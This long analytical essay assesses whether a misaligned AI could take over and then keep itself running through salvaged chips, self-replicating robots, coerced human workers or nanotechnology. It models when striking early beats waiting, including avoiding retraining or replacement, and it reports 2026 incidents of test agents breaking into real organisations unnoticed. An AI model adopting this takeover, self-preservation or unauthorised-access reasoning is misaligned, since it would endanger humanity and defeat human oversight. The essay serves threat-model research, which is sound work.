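Having many owners in the chip supply chain would make it harder for one AI to control all of it. ASML's machines, TSMC's fabs and Japan's wafer plants belong to different companies in different countries. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to frontier AI. The proposal is meant to prevent an extreme concentration of power, but it would also mean a hostile AI had more organisations to deceive.

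Separate ownership helps much less if every owner uses the same AI. Suppose an AI needs five plants and has a 50% chance of gaining control of each. If the chances are independent, it has about a 3% chance of getting them all. If all five share software with the same weakness, its chance could be as high as 50%.

**Separate control systems** address that weakness. A chip plant can let an AI plan production while engineers keep the machines' safety controls on a system the AI can't change. A power station can keep switches that only people on site can operate. These measures would protect people only as long as owners maintained them, and competition would push owners to remove anything that slowed production. Binder's point about countries applies to companies too, since those that accepted fewer checks might grow faster.

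**Rival AIs** could notice things that people missed. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-3, an older and weaker system, finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and people learn of them. China's AI later recognises what Agent-5 is doing, but makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone. A rival helps defenders only if it would gain more from exposing the plot than from joining it.

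All these advantages shrink as automation spreads. Cotra describes a later stage at which people would only get in the way of making and running AI systems. By then, she thinks, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AIs that wanted to take over the world could do so easily. Defenders would have to act on any warning before then, while people still ran enough of industry to stop it.

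### Concealment in the AI incidents of 2026

AI agents have already done things online that their developers discovered only later. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. In an August investigation, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

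Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. These incidents show that AI agents can act without permission for days or weeks before their developers understand what has happened, but not that the agents were trying to gain lasting power. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

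They are also poor evidence that an AI could hide a factory. The OpenAI agents used computers that were already running, and their attack was over in three days. A chip plant takes years to build, and construction crews, suppliers and neighbours can see it without reading computer logs. Investigators who missed it in the first week could still find it a month later.

The incidents are more relevant to who controls a factory, because software increasingly runs the machines inside. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it before OpenAI knew whose agents had done it. Similarly, inspectors could visit an automated plant, count its robots and check its electricity bills, and still not know which AI was controlling it.

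## Could a small group of surviving machines rebuild industry after a strike?

Pessimists have a serious reply to the argument from industrial power. They argue that an AI that killed everyone, if it had a few robots and a source of power, could use what people left behind to keep itself running and rebuild industry over years or decades. One LessWrong commenter wrote that an AI doesn't need to be able to make chips beforehand if it is confident that it will be able to make them later.

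### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

A pessimist and a sceptic argued about this on LessWrong in 2025. The pessimist imagined a misaligned AI so efficient that a copy as capable as a person would need only about one chip. The sceptic accepted this for the sake of argument, but thought that robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. Unless AIs had automated the economy first, the sceptic didn't expect them to be able to sustain robot production until at least 300 to 3,000 years later, because they would have little computing power and few easily mined resources.

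The pessimist then described the simplest case, in which everyone on Earth dies at once and leaves behind one AI with the ability of John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The AI can start another copy of itself whenever the robots find another chip and panel, and the robots can build more robots from scavenged parts. The pessimist asked what would break within weeks. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last for decades, especially if kept cool and free of dust. If one robot broke, the other could repair it. Even crude fingerless robots that students had built for $20,000 could cook a meal under remote control.

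The sceptic replied that the grid would collapse within days and that the AI would have no power after two weeks at most. The pessimist said the story included a solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but the pessimist thought a good electrical engineer could get round that with car batteries, wire and the panel's own electronics. The sceptic had missed the assumption that the panel was independent of the grid. Given that assumption, the sceptic agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

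By conceding this, the sceptic gave up the claim that the AI's machines would necessarily fail within months. But the concession applies only to an AI that can do first-rate engineering on one chip, and nobody has built such an AI. The sceptic still expected the first AIs capable of transforming the economy to need far more computing power, and thought people would already have lost control by the time a superintelligence could run on personal computers.

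Whether solar power solves the problem depends on how much computing the AI needs. An accelerator that draws 1.5 kilowatts uses 36 kilowatt-hours a day. In a fairly sunny place, about 7.5 kilowatts of panels would supply that on average, and the battery of one electric car could keep the chip running overnight. The panels would fit on a large roof, and two robots could look after them. If the AI needed 10,000 accelerators, it would need 75 megawatts of panels, which is a large solar farm that two robots probably couldn't maintain.

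Another LessWrong comment, which also favoured the pessimists, identified the same weak point. If operating *N* robots will always take at least *N* × 10,000 good GPUs, as some people believe, 100 million salvaged GPUs could control only 10,000 robots, and the rebuilding might stall before the AI could make more chips. That ratio looks too high for controlling the robots' movements, since Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has only about five billion parameters. But the rebuilding would also require an AI that could design a motor, which π0.7 can't do.

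### How small could the starting capacity be?

A participant in an earlier LessWrong discussion proposed a larger minimum, a single working site to start from. They were replying to an argument that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI because its electricity would soon fail. The participant thought an AI was unlikely to let the grid crash without acting. It could shut the grid down in a controlled way, stockpile energy in advance, or use a data centre connected directly to its own nuclear plant. They added that the world was installing more solar panels every day.

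The first participant largely agreed, and suggested that the AI would probably need at least a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. The participant thought these would not be very hard to obtain once AI was more integrated into the economy, but would be quite hard to obtain within a year because robots weren't good enough.

The estimates people have offered differ by a factor of a million or so.

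| Machines available | What the person proposing it expected |
|---|---|
| One robot, a room of equipment and a roof of solar panels | Enough for a clever AI |
| One chip, one solar panel and two robots | Enough, but slow |
| A data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen human-level robots | The probable minimum |
| 10,000 robots and any one computer | Hard to survive more than a few years and eventually make GPUs |
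| Millions of bodies | Needed to sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size |

Nobody has tested any of these estimates, and they aren't all for the same thing. The last, from Cotra's debate with Lee, is for the upkeep of a whole AI civilisation, which could be much larger than the group of machines that started it. The 10,000-robot estimate came from the same participant who proposed a few dozen, so even that person didn't think robots alone would be enough.

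A critic of the 10,000-robot estimate asked why so many robots would all break irreversibly within a few years. The critic also thought that "eventually" could mean centuries, because the AI would have a whole planet's GPUs to use up first. This is a good answer if the robots can repair each other and reach the chips. If they can't, the AI could run out of working robots while millions of usable GPUs sat in warehouses.

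### When do robots multiply faster than they break?

Suppose that each working robot builds *g* new ones a year from salvaged parts, and that robots break beyond repair at a rate of *d* a year. If *N* robots are working, their number changes at a rate of

(*g* − *d*) × *N*

a year. It grows only if *g* is greater than *d*. If robots last *L* years on average, *d* is 1/*L*, so each robot has to build more than one successor before it fails.

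The table shows this for three lifetimes and two building speeds. A loss rate of 12 means the AI would have to replace its whole fleet 12 times a year.

| Average life of a robot | Loss rate *d* | One robot built every two years (*g* = 0.5) | Two robots built a year (*g* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 | Fleet halves every 22 days | Fleet halves every 25 days |
| One year | 1 | Fleet halves every 17 months | Fleet doubles every 8 months |
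| Five years | 0.2 | Fleet doubles every 2.3 years | Fleet doubles every 5 months |

For their numbers to grow, robots must each build more than one successor before they wear out. That is infeasible for robots as complicated as humanoids if they last only a month, but if they last five years, they could build slowly and still succeed. If 50 robots lasted a year on average and each built two a year, there would be about 1,000 of them after three years and about a million after ten, provided they didn't run out of parts.

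In this model, a robot's life ends when it develops a fault that no other robot can fix, so better repairs raise *L* without any change to the robot's design. Lee grants that if an AI needed only about a thousand bodies, it could get by with robots that broke down once a week, constantly repairing or replacing them, but he thinks it would need far more bodies. A fleet could survive weekly breakdowns only if its robots could make repairs such as fitting a new motor.

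For the robots of 2026, *g* is probably zero without human help. In the home and factory trials, no robot replaced another's motor or built a robot out of car parts. If an AI struck today, its fleet would therefore shrink unless a much better control model quickly enabled the robots to build new ones. Better software could help a lot because it can raise *g* without any new parts, but it can do much less about worn gears. One LessWrong writer expected an AI that was still improving its own software to develop better robot control within months or years of everyone's death.

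Small fleets are also vulnerable to bad luck. If robots build and break at random, independently of each other, a fleet that starts with *n* robots eventually dies out with probability

(*d*/*g*)^*n*, when *g* is greater than *d*.

If each robot lasts a year on average and builds two more a year, a group of two has a 25% chance of dying out, while the chance for a group of 36 is negligible. If each builds only 1.1 a year on average, the chance is 83% for two robots and about 3% for 36. This supports the larger estimate of starting capacity. However, these figures assume that robots fail independently, and a single fire could destroy all 36 if they were in one building.

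Another objection, from a LessWrong reader, is that each round of copying would probably lose reliability and finesse while wearing out the original robot, so the process would never get going. If the first robots each build two successors in their lifetime, and each new generation builds only 80% as many per robot as the one before, the numbers per robot are 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82. The fifth generation doesn't replace itself, and the fleet starts to shrink. The AI could avoid some of this decline by using factory-made motors and gears, and by building measuring tools before it built many robots. It might also find good robots already made, and another reader pointed out that a single factory could contain 1,000 of them.

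### What could the machines salvage?

Surviving machines could salvage motors, bearings, cameras, wire and electronics from cars, washing machines, lifts and factories, with nobody competing for the parts. A small fleet would also have plenty of precision reducers, the gears likely to run short in a robot boom. A typical industrial arm has about six joints with a reducer in each, so the world's 5 million industrial robots contain roughly 30 million. That would be enough for 3 million humanoids of the design that Denain and Rivière use, although many of the gears would be worn or the wrong size.

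The stock of parts is finite. Suppose the machines can reach enough parts to build a million robots, and they start with 50 robots that each build two more a year.

| Average life of a robot | Years until the parts run out | Largest fleet | Time for the fleet to halve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 9.2 | About 500,000 | 8 months |
| Five years | 5.4 | About 900,000 | 3.5 years |

The shorter-lived robots reach a smaller peak because half of the parts go into replacing robots that have broken down. If the parts ran out before the AI could make more, a fleet of 500,000 would fall below 1,000 in a little over six years. Reusing parts from broken robots or limiting the fleet to a few thousand would delay this. A stable fleet of 1,000 robots that each lasted a year would take 1,000 years to use up a million sets of parts.

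The parts would not last that long, though. Lithium-ion batteries lose capacity even in storage and are often worn out after 10 to 20 years. Rubber seals crack, lubricants degrade, and many chipmaking chemicals have a shelf life of months. An AI that planned to spend fifty years building its first chip plant would have to make batteries, seals and lubricants much sooner. Robots could run from cables inside a workshop but would need portable power to fetch anything from the next town.

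A strike could also destroy what the machines would need to salvage. In the *Terminator* films, an AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war before it has robots to rebuild with. A LessWrong commenter remarked that Skynet's real mistake was to damage its own ability to build robots. An AI that intended to live on what people left behind would need a strike that left the warehouses, the data centres and the roads between them intact.

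### Would old chips be enough?

Salvage could supply a great many existing advanced chips, though no newly made ones, and the pessimists think the AI could run on the existing chips for a very long time. One of them estimates that semiconductors have a working half-life of several decades, particularly when unused, and that there would be millions of unused chips still in their packaging. The pessimist in the solar-panel discussion expected data centres to hold hundreds of millions of chips.

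Even if GPUs failed at a high rate, a useful number would survive. If the AI could collect 100 million GPUs and lost 5% of them a year, about 21 million would still work after 30 years. If it lost 20% a year, about 124,000 would. This assumes the machines could find the chips and keep them dry, which might be harder than keeping them working.

Old chips can run an AI if they have enough memory. At two bytes per parameter, a robot-control model with five billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. A model with a trillion parameters would need 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, which would take about 42 cards with 24 gigabytes each. The AI would have to link those cards, and slow connections between them would slow it down. If there were a GPU in every house on the street, as the pessimist roughly imagined, a small AI would therefore be easier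 to run on them than a large one.

Better software would reduce the number of cards needed. One participant in the earlier LessWrong discussion guessed that an AI able to kill everyone would need at most a few more doublings of efficiency to build robots or nanomachines, and that those doublings would take only weeks or months. A critic answered that the AI would need either enough robots to maintain the existing chip plants and their supply chains for ultra-pure water and silicon, or another way to make powerful computers. The participant still thought chips were unlikely to run out before the AI could easily make more, but said that somebody should work it out carefully.

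When the machines did need to make chips, they might not have to copy the present industry. The pessimist argued that people have designed supply chains for low cost at large scale, not for simplicity. An electron-beam machine, which draws a chip's pattern directly onto the wafer, is far too slow for mass production, but the pessimist believes it would be vastly easier to build than ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines and could draw finer detail. An AI with no investors to satisfy might make up for the slow speed by filling square kilometres of warehouse with millions of these machines, which people would never do.

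A small AI population wouldn't need the warehouses. If it ran on 1,000 accelerators that each lasted five years, it would need about seven wafers a year for replacements. If an electron beam took three weeks to draw one layer and each wafer had 50 layers, one machine would spend nearly three years on a wafer, so about 20 machines could keep up. Lithography therefore looks manageable, but the AI would still have to purify silicon, deposit and etch each layer, and make memory chips and photoresist. Nobody has designed the simplest supply chain that could do all this, so the pessimist's claim that it would be much simpler than today's is plausible but untested.

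### Striking early against waiting

A pessimist can believe that surviving machines could rebuild industry without thinking that striking first and rebuilding afterward is the AI's best plan. The commenter who wrote about the grid said this plan was almost certainly not the first choice, and compared it to chemotherapy, which people accept only when the alternative is worse. Whether an AI would take that risk depends on how dangerous it is to wait.

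Let *s* be the chance that a strike succeeds today, and *q* the chance that the surviving machines then rebuild. An AI that strikes today gets what it wants with probability

*s* · *q*.

Suppose it could instead wait *T* years until it could run its own industry. In each of those years there is a chance *h* that people discover it or that a rival AI replaces it. If the later strike has a chance *s*′ of succeeding, waiting pays off with probability

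*s*′ · (1 − *h*)^*T*.

This formula has no *q* because the AI would no longer have to rebuild anything. If both strikes are equally likely to succeed, the early one is better only when *q* is greater than (1 − *h*)^*T*. With a yearly risk of 20% and a wait of five years, *q* would have to be greater than 0.8^5, or about 33%.

| Yearly risk *h* | Two-year wait | Five-year wait | Ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
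| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

*Smallest chance of rebuilding at which an early strike is better*

An AI that expects to be safe for years has strong reason to wait, while one that expects to be gone soon might strike even with a very low chance of success. A later strike may also be more or less likely to succeed than an immediate one. If waiting doubled the chance of success from 40% to 80%, the threshold in the 20%, five-year case would rise from 33% to 66%. The threshold would fall if people used those years to strengthen their defences.

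When *h* is low, the formula supports AI Impacts' warning about gambling on untested skills. It also shows how sensitive the decision is to those skills. In the earlier example of twenty unfamiliar processes, *q* would be 36% if each had a 95% chance of working, and the early strike would be slightly better. At 94% each, *q* would be 29% and waiting would be better. Without trials, an AI could hardly tell 94% from 95%. It would lose little from such a small mistake, because striking early and waiting are almost equally good near the threshold. It would lose much more if it believed *q* was 60% when it was really 5%.

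If *q*, the chance that the surviving machines could rebuild industry after a successful strike, were really 40%, striking would be a sensible bet by the AI's own standards. But in 60% of the cases where the strike succeeded, humanity would die and the AI would later stop running because its machines couldn't rebuild.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar decision for an AI whose goals don't penalise harming people. The AI earns a reward *r* in every period it keeps running, with a probability *p* of shutdown in each. It can confront people at a one-time cost *C*, after which it earns *r* for ever with no risk of shutdown. A reward one period later is worth *γ* times as much to it, where *γ* is less than 1. If it also earns *r* in the period of the confrontation, then confronting is better when

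*C* < *r*/(1 − *γ*) − *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

With *γ* at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, the AI would be willing to lose almost 50 periods' reward in a confrontation. But this basic model assumes that the AI will still have power and spare parts once people are out of the way, which the optimists dispute. If the machines had only a probability *q* of continuing to run after the confrontation and earned nothing otherwise, the first term on the right would become *qr*/(1 − *γ*). With the same numbers, *q* would then have to be above about 50% for the AI to gain, even if it lost no reward in the confrontation itself.

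### How dangerous is it for an AI to wait?

People could ruin an AI's plot without discovering it. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that further training might accidentally change the AI's goal. Developers might also change it deliberately with new alignment techniques, or abandon the model for a better one. Replacing one strange goal with another would make little difference to people, but it would be a catastrophe by the standards of the original goal. The post concludes that takeover attempts might come from earlier and less capable AIs than we would otherwise expect.

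Those AIs would also be the least able to rebuild. If a company replaced its leading model every year, a model that regarded replacement as a total loss would have almost nothing to gain by waiting five years. But it would have few robots to inherit and less skill at using them, so *s* and *q* might both be close to zero. The danger is greatest if AI becomes capable of a strike while robots are spreading but before it has secured its own position, because it could then have a reasonable chance of rebuilding and a strong reason not to wait.

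An AI loses by being replaced only if the new AI wants something different. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many misaligned AIs either to care about themselves specifically or to be unsure what they would value after more thought, and so unsure whether other AIs shared their goals. A reader of its blog objected that an AI could equally believe that misaligned AIs would all come to value similar things. Suppose that a strike would certainly succeed whether it came early or late, and that the AI considered a rival's victory half as good as its own. If it waited five years, with a 20% chance each year of losing its opportunity to such a rival, waiting would be worth 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about 66% of complete success. The AI would then prefer to strike early only if its chance of rebuilding were above about 66%, twice the 33% threshold that would apply if it placed no value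 on a rival's victory.

An AI with a short future might also never attempt a takeover. *Making deals with early schemers* tells a fictional story about a misaligned model, CoCo-Q, that makes no attempt during its short time in use. Its successor, CoCo-R, is also misaligned and can automate all of AI research. CoCo-R is deployed in December 2028, and an AI takeover eventually follows. According to the post, people could have avoided deploying CoCo-R if they had made a deal with CoCo-Q and learned that it was misaligned.

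A deal would change the calculation because the AI would have something to lose by striking. If a strike had a 10% chance of success and the machines had a 33% chance of rebuilding afterwards, an early attack would give the AI about a 3% chance of getting everything it wanted. It would do better to accept any offer it valued at more than 3% of complete success, as long as it trusted people to keep the deal.

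## Could surviving people supply the missing labour?

An AI that couldn't build robots quickly enough might leave some people alive to work for it until it could. AI Impacts objects that everyone with a relevant skill would have to cooperate, but this objection is weaker if the AI has the skills itself and needs people only for manual work.

### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Forethought calls this arrangement AI-directed human labour. Workers wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them and advises each one as they work. It can also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory runs, and coordinate many people on one complicated project. This requires smarter AI but not better robots, so Forethought expects it to come before fully automated factories.

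Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, described much the same idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He pointed out that even in an advanced factory, people spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. If an AI made those decisions, an untrained person could do the job wearing a smartphone on a headset, and the world has billions of smartphones. Shulman expected people to build the first wave of robots this way. Once robots were nearly as numerous as people and worked around the clock, human manual labour would no longer be worth much.

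Computers already guide workers in simpler ways. For decades, warehouse workers have collected goods by following a computer's instructions through a headset. In a Boeing trial, trainees assembled a section of aircraft wing from 30 parts in 50 steps. Those who used augmented-reality instructions took 35% less time than those who used ordinary drawings, and the number of inexperienced trainees who got it right first time rose by 90%.

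But the Boeing trainees were following a known procedure. An AI guiding a former accountant through the repair of a seized pump would have to work out the fault during the repair, from pictures that don't show how tight a bolt feels.

Forethought gets its estimate of a tenfold gain in output by multiplying three factors:

| Factor | Increase in output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
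| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | Office workers switch to physical work |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. This is an educated guess about what AI advice could do, based on differences between existing workers and firms. The first two factors may overlap, because the best firms probably attract many of the best workers. Those firms may also have better machines, which an earpiece can't provide. Shulman suggested a gain of five to ten times from bringing workers everywhere closer to rich-country productivity, but he called this a naive view that ignores the time needed to build new tools for them.

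The third factor raises output by adding workers, so it wouldn't reduce the number of people a surviving AI needed. If the other two applied in full, the AI could get the same output from a sixth as many people.

### Tens of millions or a few thousand?

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra asked about an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces. She then explained that she meant thousands of people doing the odd jobs that millions of robots couldn't. She thinks it would be dangerous if AIs needed so few people, because an AI could then rely on a small number of coerced people or willing defectors.

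Lee agreed that an AI might be able to run a whole society by directing people through earpieces a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything. He hoped people wouldn't put up with it. But he didn't think thousands of people would be enough, even with millions of robots, because the work is too scattered for the AI to gather everyone it needed in one area. He wasn't sure whether it would need millions of people or hundreds of millions.

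Published employment figures allow a rough check on Cotra's guess that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. The International Energy Agency counted about 20 million workers in the power sector in 2019, and the International Labour Organization counted about 21 million in mining. Deloitte put the chip industry's workforce at about 2 million in 2021, and the Uptime Institute forecast that data centres would need about 2.3 million staff by 2025. The total is about 45 million.

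The total is too high in one respect, because most of these people mainly serve other customers. Data centres of all kinds used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. But the total also leaves out workers in oil and gas, transport, chemicals, steel and machine-building, and everyone who feeds and houses the workers. It therefore supports only the rough order of magnitude of Cotra's guess.

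A small AI population might need far fewer people. The next table adds up the staff of individual sites, using the earlier figures for fabs, mines, nuclear plants and data centres. It assumes two fabs, one for processors and one for memory, and 20 mines with 600 workers each. The last row adds the roughly 115,000 employees of the four big chip-equipment makers, ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

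| What the people keep going | Running total of workers |
|---|---|
| One 150-megawatt data centre and one nuclear plant | 700 |
| Two fabs as well | 4,700 |
| Twenty mines as well | 16,700 |
| The main makers of chip equipment as well | About 130,000 |

Even the last row leaves out wafer plants, chemical suppliers, ships and power lines. But many equipment-company employees design or sell new products, which the AI might not need, and salvaged metal could replace some of the mining.

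The first row matters most for an AI that is waiting for robots. Its chips could last for years, so it wouldn't need a chip factory straight away. Several hundred people might keep its data centre and nuclear plant running, at least until the reactor needed fuel. With a hydroelectric station instead, it might need only a few dozen.

Lee is probably right that a few thousand people couldn't sustain an AI civilisation with its own mines and chip industry. But a much smaller group could matter if the AI needed them only until its robots were ready.

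### The right people in the right places

A strike that killed at random could leave the AI without anyone able to do some of the work it needs. Suppose the AI depends on 1,000 specialised tasks, and only three people in the world know how to do each one. If 10% of humanity died at random, the AI would on average lose all three experts for one task. If half died, it would lose all three for 125 tasks, and if 99% died, for 970. To keep those skills available, the AI would have to spare the experts deliberately or learn what they know before the strike.

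Even if the AI had already learned the workers' skills, it would still need people near the machines. If one million people survived at random, that would be about one person in 8,000. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so roughly 2,900 of them would survive, including children and the very old. One large chip fab employs about 2,000 people. The AI could bring in workers from elsewhere, but it would then need working vehicles, fuel, and people or robots to prepare the journey.

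Food might be easier to find. The world stores more than 800 million tonnes of grain, and a person who ate nothing else would need about 250 kilograms a year, so a million people would eat about 0.03% of the stock each year. The hard part would be delivering the grain before it spoiled and supplying clean water, medicine and heating.

The earpieces also need a network. If the grid failed within a day or so, most mobile phones would soon lose their connection, and the AI could then direct people only at sites where it had set up local radio links and generators in advance. That is easier to do for one power station than for mines and factories on several continents.

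### Forced labour and sabotage

People have done skilled work under coercion. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led work on the bomber later called the Tu-2 while he was a prisoner. Soviet prison laboratories gave scientists and engineers better food than ordinary camps did, and some hope of release. Tupolev's captors freed him in 1941.

Nazi Germany used forced labour on a much larger scale. By August 1944 more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working there, about a quarter of the workforce, and most had no choice. Many worked reasonably well in factories, but underfed prisoners did much worse. Soviet prisoners in coal mines often produced no more than half as much as German miners. An AI that wanted good work would therefore have to keep its workers healthy.

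Coercion didn't prevent sabotage. At Mittelbau-Dora, concentration camp prisoners built thousands of V-2 rockets in underground tunnels. About 20,000 of the camp's 60,000 prisoners died, and the SS hanged more than 200 whom it accused of sabotage. Some of the rockets failed, but nobody knows how many failures the prisoners caused, because the design was new, the SS had every reason to blame prisoners, and the most successful sabotage may have passed for poor work.

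At the Sachsenhausen camp, about 140 prisoners forged British banknotes good enough to fool banks. The SS then told them to forge American dollars. The prisoners expected the SS to kill them once they had finished, so they worked as slowly as they dared, and by early 1945 they had produced only samples.

An AI's workers would be in much the same position if they knew that it had killed almost everyone else and that robots would replace them. Each robot they finished would bring them closer to being unnecessary. The AI could promise to keep them safe, but they would have little reason to believe it.

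An AI could watch surviving workers much more closely than the SS watched its prisoners. A camera on every head would make it hard to loosen a bolt unseen, and software could compare each worker's results with everyone else's. But one mistake in a chip factory can ruin a lot of work. In 2019 a faulty batch of photoresist from a supplier spoiled so many of TSMC's wafers that the company expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter. That was an accident, but a worker who wanted to cause a similar loss would need only one opportunity, and the AI might not be able to tell whether the loss was deliberate.

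Volunteers would be more useful. If one person in 10,000 were willing to serve such an AI, today's population would include about 800,000 volunteers. The AI could choose the healthiest and most capable, move them to the right sites before the strike, and hide its full plan from them. Whether volunteers would be enough depends on the numbers in Cotra and Lee's debate. A few hundred could run a power station, but a workforce of tens of millions would have to include many people who hated the AI.

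### Mass death before automation

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tells a story in which an AI called Sable secretly causes a pandemic but keeps most people alive at first. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Sable doesn't kill everyone immediately because it couldn't survive if nobody maintained its data centres.

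SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a scenario in which 10% of humanity, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, has died six months after the outbreak. Because companies have lost so many workers, they no longer resist automation. People devote every GPU in the world to Sable's smaller sibling, which designs their treatments. About a year later the illness returns, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. A shrinking human population then runs the infrastructure alongside the robots.

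Humanity dies only after Sable has become superintelligent and developed far more advanced machines. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, Sable needs either nanotechnology or enough automated factories and robots to keep the power on, whichever comes first. It may then kill people directly, or they may die as a side effect of its industry.

In the book's scenario, Sable needs living workers for years, which is much closer to the optimists' view of industry than Yudkowsky's earlier picture of everyone dying at once. The scenario also avoids most of the problems of forced labour, because Sable's workers think they are fighting a disease with the help of a useful machine and have no reason to sabotage it.

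But the story requires Sable to hide its part in the deaths of hundreds of millions of people and to keep society working while they die. The reviewer found the plot needlessly dramatic and thought companies would hand the economy to AI anyway because it made economic sense, as they do in *AI 2027*. If so, an AI would gain little from causing a pandemic to speed up automation and would risk exposure. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as illustrations and predict only the ending.

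### Control first, extinction later

An AI that needs human workers has to control or deceive them until robots can do the work, and it can't kill everyone before then.

How much power the workers would have depends on how easily the AI could replace them. If it needed 45 million people and only 50 million were left, it could hardly withstand a general strike, and killing the strikers would leave it with too few workers. If it needed 1,000 and a million were left, it could punish or starve anyone who refused and find someone else. The workers would have even less power if the AI became better at directing them, because untrained people could then replace specialists.

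The survivors' power would also shrink with every robot they built. The best time to resist would therefore be early, when many of them might not know who had caused the disaster or whether the AI meant to spare them.

This means an AI could become dangerous well before it was self-sufficient. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra therefore warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safeguards in place.

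## Could engineered biology or nanotechnology replace robots?

An AI might need neither robots nor surviving workers if it could direct tiny machines or organisms that copied themselves from common materials. Bacteria already copy themselves this way. According to Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World*, one bacterium becomes more than a million after 20 generations.

The proposal to replace robots with engineered biology or nanotechnology assumes that such machines are physically possible, that an AI could design them with few experiments, and that they could run or build computers. Living cells prove that microscopic things can copy themselves, but they give little reason to think such things could keep an AI running.

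### From Drexler's assemblers to Cotra's second route

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would build things, including other assemblers, by holding reactive molecules in precise positions. Drexler hoped for enormous benefits but warned that replicating assemblers and thinking machines threatened life on Earth. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he worked out the physics of a nanofactory, a desktop machine in which tiny conveyors and arms would join molecules into larger and larger parts.

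Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* uses nanotechnology to help argue that AI could do without people. In its main example, an AI gets people to make the first molecular machines without telling them what the machines are for. These build better machines, which run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, because he expects a sufficiently intelligent system to find something at least as good.

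Cotra treats nanotechnology and robots as separate routes to self-sufficiency. In her debate with Lee, she imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing laboratory research until it produces small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. People and robots would do the laboratory work, so the AI would still need one or the other until its new machines worked.

Yudkowsky's machines would have to do more than Drexler's nanofactory. Drexler wrote in 2003 that his design contained no living cells and no roaming nanobots. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop such a device, a nanofactory would need electricity, cooling, and a feedstock of simple hydrocarbons such as propane. A working nanofactory could therefore replace many factories, but it would still stop if the power failed.

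### Fast copying and the fruit-fly argument

A machine that made all its own parts from air, water and sunlight would have no long supply chain, so the AI wouldn't need quartz from North Carolina or lithography machines from the Netherlands. The AI could also start in a laboratory, which is much harder to recognise from outside than a chip plant.

The biggest change would be speed. Drexler argued that moving parts a million times smaller can work a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery can produce a million times as much. By that rule alone, a factory that took a year to make its own weight in products would take about 32 seconds at a millionth of the size. Bacteria are much slower than that but still very fast by industrial standards.

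Forethought uses living things to estimate how quickly machines might eventually multiply. The table applies its figures to a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, which would take bacteria three hours and fruit flies three days.

| What multiplies | Doubling time | Time to multiply a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Hours | 2.5 days |
| Fruit flies | Days | 2 months |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | 2.3 years |
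| The first robot factories | About a year | 20 years |

Forethought doesn't rely on the bacteria because they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, but the flies are weak and may be too limited to rebuild an economy, so Forethought offers rats as a more cautious example. It concludes that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) answers that fruit flies show only that physical things can double very fast. Nobody knows whether the comparison holds for machines built by an AI, and someone else could always choose a different animal for the comparison. Flies also grow by eating food that other organisms have made, and they produce only more flies. An AI would need its machines to stop copying themselves at some point and make something useful.

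Forethought also expects robot factories to come before nanotechnology. It expects the robots' growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in their number. If it took three doublings, the number of robots would have to grow more than 100-million-fold before their doubling time fell from a year to a day. An AI that reached nanotechnology this way would already have its own industry. Forethought allows that an AI might develop nanotechnology sooner, but fast-breeding animals are no evidence of that.

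### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. The two argued about this in letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Smalley's best-known objection was that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. He argued that controlling every atom in a reaction would take more fingers than could fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole molecules, as enzymes do, and the bonds within each molecule would hold its atoms in place.

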